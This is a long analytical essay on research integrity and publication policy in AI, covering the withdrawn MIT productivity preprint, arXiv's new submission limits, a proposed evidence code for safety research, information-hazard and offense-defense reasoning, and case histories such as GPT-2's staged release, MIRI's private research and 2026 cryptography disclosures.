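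According to the Wall Street Journal, the doubts began in January 2025, when a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the preprint. He questioned how the tool worked and how a lab he had never heard of could have made such gains. The economists took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

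On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author, Toner-Rodgers, had left. MIT contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper, and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT understood that only an author could request a withdrawal, and it had told Toner-Rodgers to do so, but he hadn't.

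Withdrawing the paper from arXiv wouldn't have erased it, because arXiv treats everything it announces as part of the permanent record. Acemoglu and Autor said that researchers were already discussing the paper extensively and that it was affecting projections about AI and science. News stories about the correction could reach some people who had read the original coverage, but nobody could find every forecast or briefing that used the 44% figure.

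MIT, citing student privacy law, did not explain what its review had found. Readers know that they shouldn't rely on the paper, but they don't know which parts of it, if any, were real. The correction removes one piece of evidence that AI tools speed up research, but it doesn't show that they fail to do so.

### Did openness spread the error or expose it?

Open publication both spread the error in Toner-Rodgers's paper and helped correct it, but the error spread faster. The preprint attracted attention quickly, while the public correction took nearly six months. If he had sent the paper only to the journal, few people would have relied on it during those months.

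The journal might not have caught the problem, though. Its reviewers would probably have been economists looking at the same tables that had impressed other economists. The person who raised doubts knew materials science, and he could read the paper or hear about it in the news because it was public. A false paper that had passed peer review would have been harder to discredit.

Readers could access the paper but not its data. *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits* (Ha, 2025) described the lab as "large-but-unidentified". Because outsiders didn't know which company it was, they couldn't ask whether the experiment had taken place and could only point out that the story seemed implausible. Only a university with authority over the author was able to go further.

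Confidentiality also slowed the correction. More than three months passed between the start of MIT's review and its public statement, and the Congressional Research Service report came out during that time. A short notice in February that the paper was under review would have warned readers, but it would have been unfair to the student if the doubts had proved unfounded.

### Are journalists more careful now?

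Reporters can do some checking of their own before they cover a preprint. *Science in motion*, a study based on interviews with 19 health and science journalists during the pandemic, found that they weighed the benefit to the public against the risk of spreading misinformation. But researchers writing for Nieman Lab found that many outlets covering COVID-19 preprints did not mention that the studies were preprints.

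News coverage of preprints has fallen since the pandemic. In *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic*, Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024) counted how often 92 English-language news outlets mentioned preprints from nine archives between 2014 and 2023, and used the pre-pandemic trend to project later coverage. By December 2023, the outlets were mentioning preprints about 474 times a month, 68% below the projected 1,474. Preprints made up 2.1% of all mentions of research, instead of the projected 3.5%.

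The 68% is the gap between actual coverage and a projection that assumes the earlier growth would have continued. Mentions of journal articles were also below projection, by 35%, which suggests that outlets covered less research overall than expected. Alperin and colleagues think that journalists became more cautious about unreviewed work after seeing flawed COVID-19 preprints spread. Their explanation fits the earlier interviews, but the counts alone can't show why coverage fell.

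The decline may not apply to all AI research. The researchers estimated no shortfall in mentions of preprints on arXiv, where most AI preprints appear, but the estimate is so imprecise that a rise or fall of nearly half would also fit the data. Mentions of preprints on SSRN, an archive popular with legal and social science researchers, were 94% below projection. News outlets may therefore cover new technical AI papers as readily as before but pay much less attention to preprints on AI law and policy. The data end a year before the MIT preprint, which several major outlets covered although it had not been reviewed.

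### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

arXiv's peer-review requirement for computer science reviews and position papers dates from 31 October 2025. A review article summarizes existing research, and a position paper argues for a point of view. According to the announcement, *Attention Authors*, a journal or conference must have accepted the paper before arXiv will even consider it. Authors must include documentation of the peer review, and arXiv will probably reject papers that arrive without it.

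arXiv's explanation, quoted by 404 Media, was that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce. Many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had never formally accepted either type of paper, but moderators had let some in, particularly reviews by known researchers on subjects of academic interest.

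The rule does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social impact of technology, as The Decoder reported. A researcher who measures how a hiring program treats older applicants can still post her results immediately. If she writes an essay arguing that employers should stop using such programs, it must pass peer review before she can post it. Many papers in AI ethics combine new evidence with a literature review and an argument, so moderators have to decide how to classify each one.

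In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested whom the rule would affect by having a language model identify reviews on arXiv from their titles and abstracts, counting position papers as reviews. It classed 49.2% of papers in the "Computers and Society" category as reviews, compared with 2.4% in computer vision. They warned that arXiv could lose about half its papers on computers and society. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because authors can still post these papers once they pass peer review, and moderators may classify papers differently from the model.

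Elazar and Antoniak also questioned whether the rule targets the right papers. A commercial detector flagged 43.3% of the computer science reviews from 2025 as AI-written and 23.3% of the other papers. But reviews are a small minority, so the detector flagged almost six times as many other papers as reviews. These figures probably overstate how many papers AI wrote from start to finish. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9% of them.

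The study was also limited to papers that arXiv had posted, so its data wouldn't include any hours moderators were already spending on rejecting poor reviews. It gives good evidence that the rule misses most AI-written papers, but it can't show how much time the rule saves.

Another objection is that the rule hurts early-career authors. A literature review is often a doctoral student's first substantial piece of writing, and a student looking for a job can't easily wait a year for a journal. Established researchers can rely on their reputations to spread an unreviewed essay. The rule would be especially hard on the law student who posted short policy briefs on arXiv because conferences wouldn't take them, since he would now need the kind of acceptance he couldn't get.

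Authors can post elsewhere. Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited the university's own researchers to deposit their reviews and position papers. An independent researcher may have no such repository, and readers are less likely to look on a personal website. But newcomers with something useful to say also suffer when hundreds of machine-written reviews appear alongside theirs. A quick, light review of position papers by volunteers from the field would help them more than a blanket requirement for journal or conference acceptance, though someone would have to recruit the volunteers.

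### More limits in 2026

arXiv has added other restrictions since then. From 21 January 2026, it stopped accepting a university email address as grounds for letting a new author post. In May, it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. CERN Courier (2026) gave another example: a leftover note from the language model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

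The broadest change came on 1 October, when arXiv limited every author in every subject to two new submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support requests.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the two-paper cap, which doesn't affect the many authors who submit only one.

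Avasthi (2026), who opposes both the cap and the 2025 rule, argued that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science becomes public. She noted that rejected papers also count towards the cap, so a moderator's mistake can use up half an author's monthly allowance. SocArXiv, the social science archive that paused most AI submissions in 2025, has accepted being limited by human time. Cohen wrote that its moderators would keep making the judgements themselves rather than "defer to automated systems".

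None of these measures would have stopped the MIT preprint. It was an ordinary research paper by a single author at a famous university, and the problem was in the data.

### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code that would require authors to provide more evidence when more depends on their claims. Navaie argues that ordinary peer review is too weak for AI safety because a false assurance could lead to a catastrophe. The code has eight principles, including full reporting of results and independent verification, and sorts claims into four tiers.

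| Tier | Type of claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Clear labels on speculation, a list of uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental results meant to guide other research | An analysis plan, all results including negative ones, and the materials needed to repeat the work |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Independent replication or an attempt by outsiders to break the result, a report on attacks tried, and an audit of uncertainties |
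| T3 | Claims used to justify deployment or governance decisions | All eight principles, unless a documented information hazard justifies an exception |

The code lets authors withhold some material. At level L0, the source code, results and, where the law allows, data are public. At L1, authors remove dangerous details from the public version, and at L2 they give sensitive material only to vetted outsiders. At L3, they release the material later but announce straight away that it exists and why they are holding it back. A committee that includes someone independent of the study must approve any restriction and record it in a public log.

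A similar requirement in economics might have exposed the MIT preprint before newspapers covered it. Toner-Rodgers could have left the company unnamed in the paper and still let a vetted outsider inspect its records, as at L2. A refusal would have been a warning sign.

Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for signs of these practices. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and he coded them alone. Even so, if half of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would almost always include at least one that did.

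It is not known whether the code would make research more reliable. In a separate test on eight papers, a second person scored three of them and agreed with the first scores 83% of the time, which suggests people can apply the criteria fairly consistently. But nobody has shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable, and Navaie describes the code as a proposal, not "a validated intervention".

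A small team could meet the lower tiers with little extra work. Labelling speculation takes minutes, and a careful team already keeps most of what it needs for T1. T2 is much harder to meet. Suppose two researchers at a nonprofit find that a training method makes models less deceptive. They would have to persuade another team to repeat the work or try to refute it, and perhaps pay for the computing time. A large company could do this more easily. Navaie acknowledges that the code could entrench well-resourced organisations, and suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for independent checks. He also proposes shared testing tools and free computing time for the people who do them.

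Another problem with T3 is that it covers claims that justify governance decisions as well as deployment. If the nonprofit found that a product already on sale was dangerous and urged a regulator to act, it could have to provide as much evidence as a company arguing that the product was safe. But a false assurance may expose millions of people to harm, which is worse than the delay to a useful product that a false alarm may cause. It would be more sensible to let the nonprofit publish its warning with T1 evidence and have the regulator pay for the replication.

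## How can one tell whether publishing a finding does more harm than good?

Publishing a finding can do harm even when the finding is true. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A finding can be useful and hazardous for the same reason. For example, a study of how people get past a chatbot's safeguards helps both the developer who has to repair them and anyone who wants to get past them.

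Detailed data, such as the design of a weapon, are an obvious hazard. A general idea can be one too, because people try harder once they know something is possible. Bostrom also described an "attention hazard", which comes from pointing to facts that are already public. Suppose researchers test twenty published attacks on chatbots and rank them by how often they succeed. Publishing the ranking reveals no new attack, but it saves an attacker from having to try all twenty. Safety research is prone to this hazard because so much of it consists of looking for the worst weaknesses.

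Secrecy can also attract attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom called "rather dull", became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to carry on as if it didn't exist, since ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers weighed an attention hazard. They found that language models can help people with little training in biology match or outperform experts on some sensitive tasks. They accepted that reporting this carried a risk, but argued that hiding it would make the technology harder to govern. They published the overall results and left out practical instructions.

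### Who gains from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing a finding will help people who would deliberately misuse it (attackers) more than anyone who could prevent the harm (defenders).

The harm from publishing a finding depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge without it. Some could work it out themselves, and those who did might tell others. If most attackers would soon have the method anyway, publishing it adds little to the danger. This is more likely for a software bug, which many people could find, than for an original scientific insight.

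Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that another team will soon publish the same result. Leibowicz and colleagues reported this argument after the GPT-2 dispute, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject it because if every team reasons this way, every team publishes. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good rule where a field can coordinate, but a team that knows its rivals will publish next month regardless would achieve very little by waiting.

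Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some never read research, and others lack the skill or equipment to apply it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. The form of publication affects who is in this zone. Working code helps even people who could not have written it, while an insight mainly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves.

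The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem or may be unable to act on the paper. Three more factors then determine how much good publication does:

- how many more people will start looking for a solution
- whether an effective solution exists
- how difficult and costly it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

### Why openness may protect less in AI

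Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to work because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, and the maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Each building would have needed manual work, and its owners would have lost the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal.

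Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, exploiting the way people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Researchers can warn the public to be suspicious, but constant suspicion is tiring and may make people doubt genuine calls.

Automatic detection of AI-generated material is one possible defence, but attackers can adapt to it. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring private calls. Large technology companies, which often have to provide the defences, employ many AI researchers, so they may not need a published paper to learn of a problem.

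Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how often this happens. Their criteria suggest that AI findings vary a great deal. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, much as it would patch a website, but it can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

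### A worked example

Suppose 100 people would misuse a certain method if they knew it, and 60 of them would find it without help. Publication informs all 100, but it also lets defenders block a share of them, *d*, so 100(1 − *d*) succeed. Publication reduces harm only if fewer than 60 succeed, so *d* must be greater than 40%.

The share of attacks that defenders must block for publication to help depends on how many attackers would have found the method anyway. If 100 attackers would use a published method, defenders must block more than 10% of attacks if 90 of them would have found it anyway, and more than 90% if only ten would have. The argument for publishing is therefore stronger for a common software bug than for a new scientific insight.

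Now suppose defenders can block 70% of attackers, but need time to put the fix in place. Everyone who knows the method and isn't blocked attacks once a month. If nobody publishes, the 60 attackers who find it themselves make 720 attacks in a year. If the researchers publish at once, there are 100 attacks a month until the fix is in place and 30 a month afterwards.

| Fix in place after | Attacks in a year if published at once | Compared with 720 if never published |
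|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 360 | 360 fewer |
| 3 months | 570 | 150 fewer |
| 6 months | 780 | 60 more |
| 9 months | 990 | 270 more |

Publication reduces harm over the year only if the fix is ready within about five months. A fix that blocks 50% must be ready in less than two and a half months. An effective fix can therefore come too late to justify immediate publication.

Telling defenders first results in fewer attacks than either immediate publication or silence. If defenders spend six months installing the fix before anyone else hears of the method, the 60 attackers make 360 attacks in that time. The researchers then publish, and all 100 attackers know the method, but only 30 get through each month, which brings the year's total to 540.

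A private head start is useful only if defenders act quickly enough. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses this for the release of AI models, but the reasoning also applies to findings. Defenders must have their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers need a little over a year on average to find one. If defenders need six months on average and, as Commey assumes, each side's chance of succeeding stays constant over time, a one-year head start would work about 64% of the time and a three-month one only about 35%.

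Commey points out that withholding a finding delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. It may therefore delay a small charity trying to protect itself for longer than a criminal group with money. But release isn't necessarily better, because it may also help many less capable attackers who would otherwise have had nothing.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats all attackers as equally dangerous. If the 60 who would find the method anyway cause 90% of the harm, publication is worthwhile if it prevents just over 10% of the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against the opposite mistake of considering only the most capable attackers, such as governments, and ignoring everyone who would gain from reading the paper.

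A finding could also do harm through accidents, even if nobody wanted to misuse it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues worry that published methods for building powerful AI will reach careless developers as well as careful ones. Bostrom had a similar worry about racing.

The most serious omission is the public's interest in knowing. If defenders install the fix privately after six months and the researchers never publish, only 18 of the 60 attackers get through each month from then on, and the total for the year falls to 468. By this measure, permanent secrecy is better than publishing once the fix is ready. But customers wouldn't learn that the product had been unsafe, other researchers couldn't check whether the fix worked, and voters would have less evidence on which to judge the company or its regulator.

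Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left such benefits out of their framework. They wrote that a publication might be worthwhile even if it made security worse, and that their framework should be only one consideration among several. The value of an informed public is hard to quantify, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero.

### Why reasonable people disagree

The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI, states that AI research should remain accessible to all. It also states that restricting access is prudent when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya used this conflict to ask why people in the field disagree about publication.

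They thought a few people value openness so highly that they would oppose any restriction on principle. Most disagreements, they suggested, come from three kinds of belief:

- **Risks.** Some people mainly fear misuse. Others fear that secrecy will leave a few rich companies and countries in control of AI.
- **Effectiveness.** Some think that withholding a result is futile because somebody else will soon release it. Others think that even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare.
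- **Future needs.** People who expect much more dangerous systems soon want to develop careful habits now, even if current findings don't need them. People who expect such systems much later see less reason to bother.

Two researchers could agree about the danger of a paper and still disagree about publishing it. One might believe that 90 of 100 attackers would find the method without the paper, and the other that only ten would. Evidence could narrow that disagreement, but it is less likely to help if one of them wants to withhold a harmless paper so that the field gets used to withholding papers.

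Whittlestone and Ovadya offered this as a hypothesis and did not survey anyone. They also pointed out that researchers seldom publish everything. Many leave out code or data for practical or commercial reasons, so most publication already falls somewhere between complete openness and secrecy. In a companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), they argued that some kinds of caution don't conflict with the most important aspects of openness.

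### Options between publishing and withholding

Partnership on AI describes several ways to publish a risky finding without releasing everything to everyone at once. Researchers can combine them, for example by giving vetted readers the full paper and the public a shorter version.

| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Authors wait for safeguards, a fixed date or an outside event | A competitor may release similar work before the safeguards are ready |
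| Staged release | Authors publish less sensitive parts first and watch what happens | Serious misuse may begin only after the last stage |
| Partial publication | Authors describe the result but leave out some code, data or details | Others can't fully check the work, and someone may reconstruct the missing part |
| Vetted readers | Authors share the full work with people they trust | Checking applicants takes effort and may exclude newcomers |

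A fixed date has an advantage over an open-ended delay, because it commits the authors to publishing. Vetting recipients is harder in AI than in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually knows which company to tell. Nobody is responsible for people believing realistic fake videos. An AI researcher could tell people who work on detecting such videos, but anyone can claim to do that.

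Researchers who delay publication can also lose credit for a discovery. Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. Nobody can recover the paper from the code, but once the paper is released, anyone can confirm that it matches. Wasil and colleagues similarly recommend storing findings in private repositories that record the date. Either method would protect a doctoral student's claim to have made a discovery first, but employers couldn't judge the paper until it was released.

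### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to each of three groups. Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used, and should routinely discuss consequences as part of their work. Research leaders should review possible harms early and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

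Partnership on AI wants a separate review of possible harm because weighing harm takes different expertise from judging research quality. Ordinary peer reviewers would assess only how thoroughly authors discuss the risks. A second group, with expertise in several fields, would consider whether to redact part of the paper, release it in stages or limit access to the code. This group shouldn't rely only on the risks authors admit, because authors might then play risks down to avoid rejection.

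The white paper says that restrictions should be rare and that most research should reach as many people as possible. It also acknowledges problems with its own advice. Peer reviewers are already overworked, and a published list of possible misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for attackers. It suggests that authors report computing power, which helps defenders estimate who could copy the work but can also show copiers what they need.

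### Can security be an excuse?

A company that wants to protect a profitable discovery can claim that publishing it would be dangerous. Crootof (2019) called this "the pretext problem" in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. It is reasonable to suspect such a pretext. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that AI researchers who withheld results at that time usually did so for intellectual property reasons. Partnership on AI also found it difficult to distinguish real concern about harm from an effort to protect valuable technology.

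The usual reply is that publication can't be undone, whereas a company can still release a withheld paper later. Wasil and colleagues think this is a reason for caution when the consequences are very uncertain. Crootof accepts the point but warns that applying it strictly would paralyse research, because nobody can prove that a finding will never cause harm.

Withholding isn't fully reversible either. If a company finds that its product gives dangerous medical advice and waits a year to say so, it can't undo the harm to people who relied on the product during that year. The reply also doesn't address the suspicion about motives, since a company could use it to justify keeping any discovery secret forever. The reply supports a short delay with a fixed end better than it supports indefinite secrecy.

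To address the pretext problem, Crootof proposed that companies explain what a system can do and why they are withholding details, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. Anthropic and OpenAI did part of this in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Outsiders can judge such reasons only if they can check them independently.

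Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures, so that laboratories couldn't use the risk of misuse as an excuse not to publish. Navaie proposes such a procedure in the July 2026 code for safety research. For each restriction, a committee would fill in and sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, whether removing some details would be enough, and when the committee would reconsider. The committee's members would be named publicly, and outsiders could challenge the decision.

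The date for reconsidering is especially useful because anyone can check whether the committee meets it. The procedure is weaker inside companies, where the company's own safety team can replace the outside expert if the work involves proprietary knowledge. The code requires a named external reviewer only for stronger claims, such as that a method reduces catastrophic failures. A company could therefore restrict a less ambitious result largely on its own judgement.

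The public may learn that an assessment took place even if its findings are never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses agreements under which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. One possible clause would let the company block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates, so journalists would at least know what to ask about.

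### The argument in 2026

AI systems that do research themselves have made the question more urgent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems could produce dangerous knowledge quickly and that unconditional openness may no longer be viable. It favours "structured access" for sensitive work, in which approved institutions use the AI system through a monitored online service. The provider would check users' identities, keep records and cut off anyone who misused the system.

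Tomašev and colleagues accept that restricting access concentrates power and that wider access might help people find countermeasures sooner. They think restriction may still be better for some risks, particularly biological ones. They work at Google DeepMind, which could end up running a restricted-access service, so others have reason to examine who would decide which institutions to trust.

Other recent proposals are narrower. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) keeps open access as the default for biological data and would restrict only a small part of new data, with stricter controls for higher risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends controls on dangerous capabilities and exceptionally hazardous instructions, and warns that broad suppression could hold back medicine and defensive research. Both approaches would leave nearly all AI ethics research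 and most safety research unrestricted.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce limits on AI research. One of its options would require high-risk organisations to submit their results to an official authority before publishing. The authority would check whether the work fell into a forbidden category, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers. This would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest, but the authority could delay or block findings that embarrassed a government. It would need an appeals process and firm deadlines to prevent that.

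People who support openness disagree about how far it should go. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) found that participants in its discussions were divided over whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals, and whether it should be mandatory or conditional. Someone who sees openness as a means can accept delaying publication by six months to protect people, while someone who sees it as a goal in itself will count the delay as a loss even if it prevents an attack.

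## What has been withheld for safety, and what came of it?

AI researchers have withheld work for safety reasons in different ways. OpenAI delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months in 2019 and released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept most of its new research private from 2018, so outsiders can't tell whether that research was dangerous or even useful. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings in December 2026, everyone else had to act on a warning without seeing the evidence.

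### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

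Most readers heard from the press that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Wired called it "too dangerous to make public" in a headline, and The Guardian attributed a similar view to its creators in its own headline.

Outsiders could read the paper and try the small model, but they couldn't see how well the full model usually performed. The full model's most famous sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI acknowledged that the story took ten tries, but outsiders couldn't see the other nine. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, that releasing the full model would make people warier of fake text, just as knowing about Photoshop makes them warier of photographs.

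Other people soon built similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had trained one and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he wanted researchers to get used to caution before more powerful systems arrived. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and reasoned that anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could train one too.

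OpenAI meanwhile released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Between stages, it worked with four outside research groups and looked for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported finding no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. People there had discussed misusing it, but such discussion had declined by May. Public forums reveal little about what governments or organised criminals do, so the findings were reassuring only about less capable attackers.

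The outside groups found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version released in August. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also flagged 5% of human-written articles, and one article in 100 was machine-written, about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

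The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. The model may never have been very useful to attackers, or they may have used it without anyone noticing. The last two and a half months of the delay can't have protected much, since anyone could already download the students' version. The earlier months gave researchers time to study the risks, and they published what they found.

GPT-2 is now easy to reproduce. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained an equivalent of the full model in a day for about $672. Companies also have more ways to limit access. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service in 2020, so it could cut off users who misbehaved. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious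 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results private unless it decided to release them. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, he explained that MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles behind advanced AI. Insights into those principles might help someone build a powerful system before anyone knew how to control it.

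Soares also thought that privacy would help the research itself. Staff could follow an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to share, and wouldn't have to spend time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. This reasoning would apply equally to harmless work. Despite the policy, MIRI continued to publish some theory, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's 2021 work on time and causation.

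Outsiders could check almost nothing about the private work. They couldn't point out mistakes in arguments they hadn't read or judge whether an idea was dangerous enough to justify hiding it. Donors had the same difficulty. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety charities each year, complained that the policy made MIRI hard to assess.

The policy also made recruitment harder, because a researcher considering a job at MIRI couldn't read most of the work she would be contributing to. MIRI met many potential recruits at workshops, which suited people who could travel and already knew somebody in the field. Nobody has measured how many good candidates MIRI lost.

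Two years later, MIRI gave up on its main private research programme. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon, another of its leaders, wrote that the programme had largely failed, because Soares and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it. MIRI didn't publish most of the work, so other researchers couldn't learn which approaches had failed or why, and might spend years on the same ideas.

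MIRI then turned increasingly to the public. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to developing powerful AI. In January 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would take priority over research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers can judge the book's arguments as written, but they can't see any evidence for or against them that MIRI's private research may have produced.

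### Could the field agree on a policy?

MIRI's decision applied only to its own staff. In *Needed: AI infohazard policy* (2020), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that it was unreasonable to expect every researcher to work out alone what to publish. She wanted a public debate about the criteria, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with a dangerous result. She expected most results to remain publishable, because no single group was likely to solve the problem of safe AI by itself, but she thought secrecy might become more important if one group came close.

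Conjecture, a safety company that Leahy had co-founded, published its internal rules in 2022, which classed projects as secret, private or public depending on who could know about them. Other groups could then copy the rules, and outsiders got some idea of how the company made decisions, though they still couldn't tell whether those decisions were good.

The argument became more concrete with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns. In 2022, another team used this finding while designing a new type of language model. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed whether such work might speed up AI development more than it improved safety. They recommended publishing most of it widely, but showing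 the riskiest work to a small trusted group first.

Open publication also attracts newcomers, who often learn interpretability by reading and repeating published experiments. A strict policy would therefore deprive the field of future researchers as well as outside criticism. Case-by-case decisions avoid much of that loss, but they depend on researchers recognising a risky result, and the people who discovered induction heads could hardly have predicted every use of them. Researchers still haven't agreed on a common policy, and Navaie's 2026 code is one of the latest attempts to provide one.

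### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. A large quantum computer would break much of the cryptography that protects the internet today, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Moving to them takes years because organisations have to find and replace the old methods throughout their systems.

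On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In their joint statement, they said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. But in a separate notice, the NSA described a "significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move immediately. None of the agencies named the companies or the affected methods.

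Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and refused to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They promised to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

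The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the government had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it. The NSA has disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). Outsiders can't tell how far the secrecy was the companies' own choice and how far it was due to government pressure.

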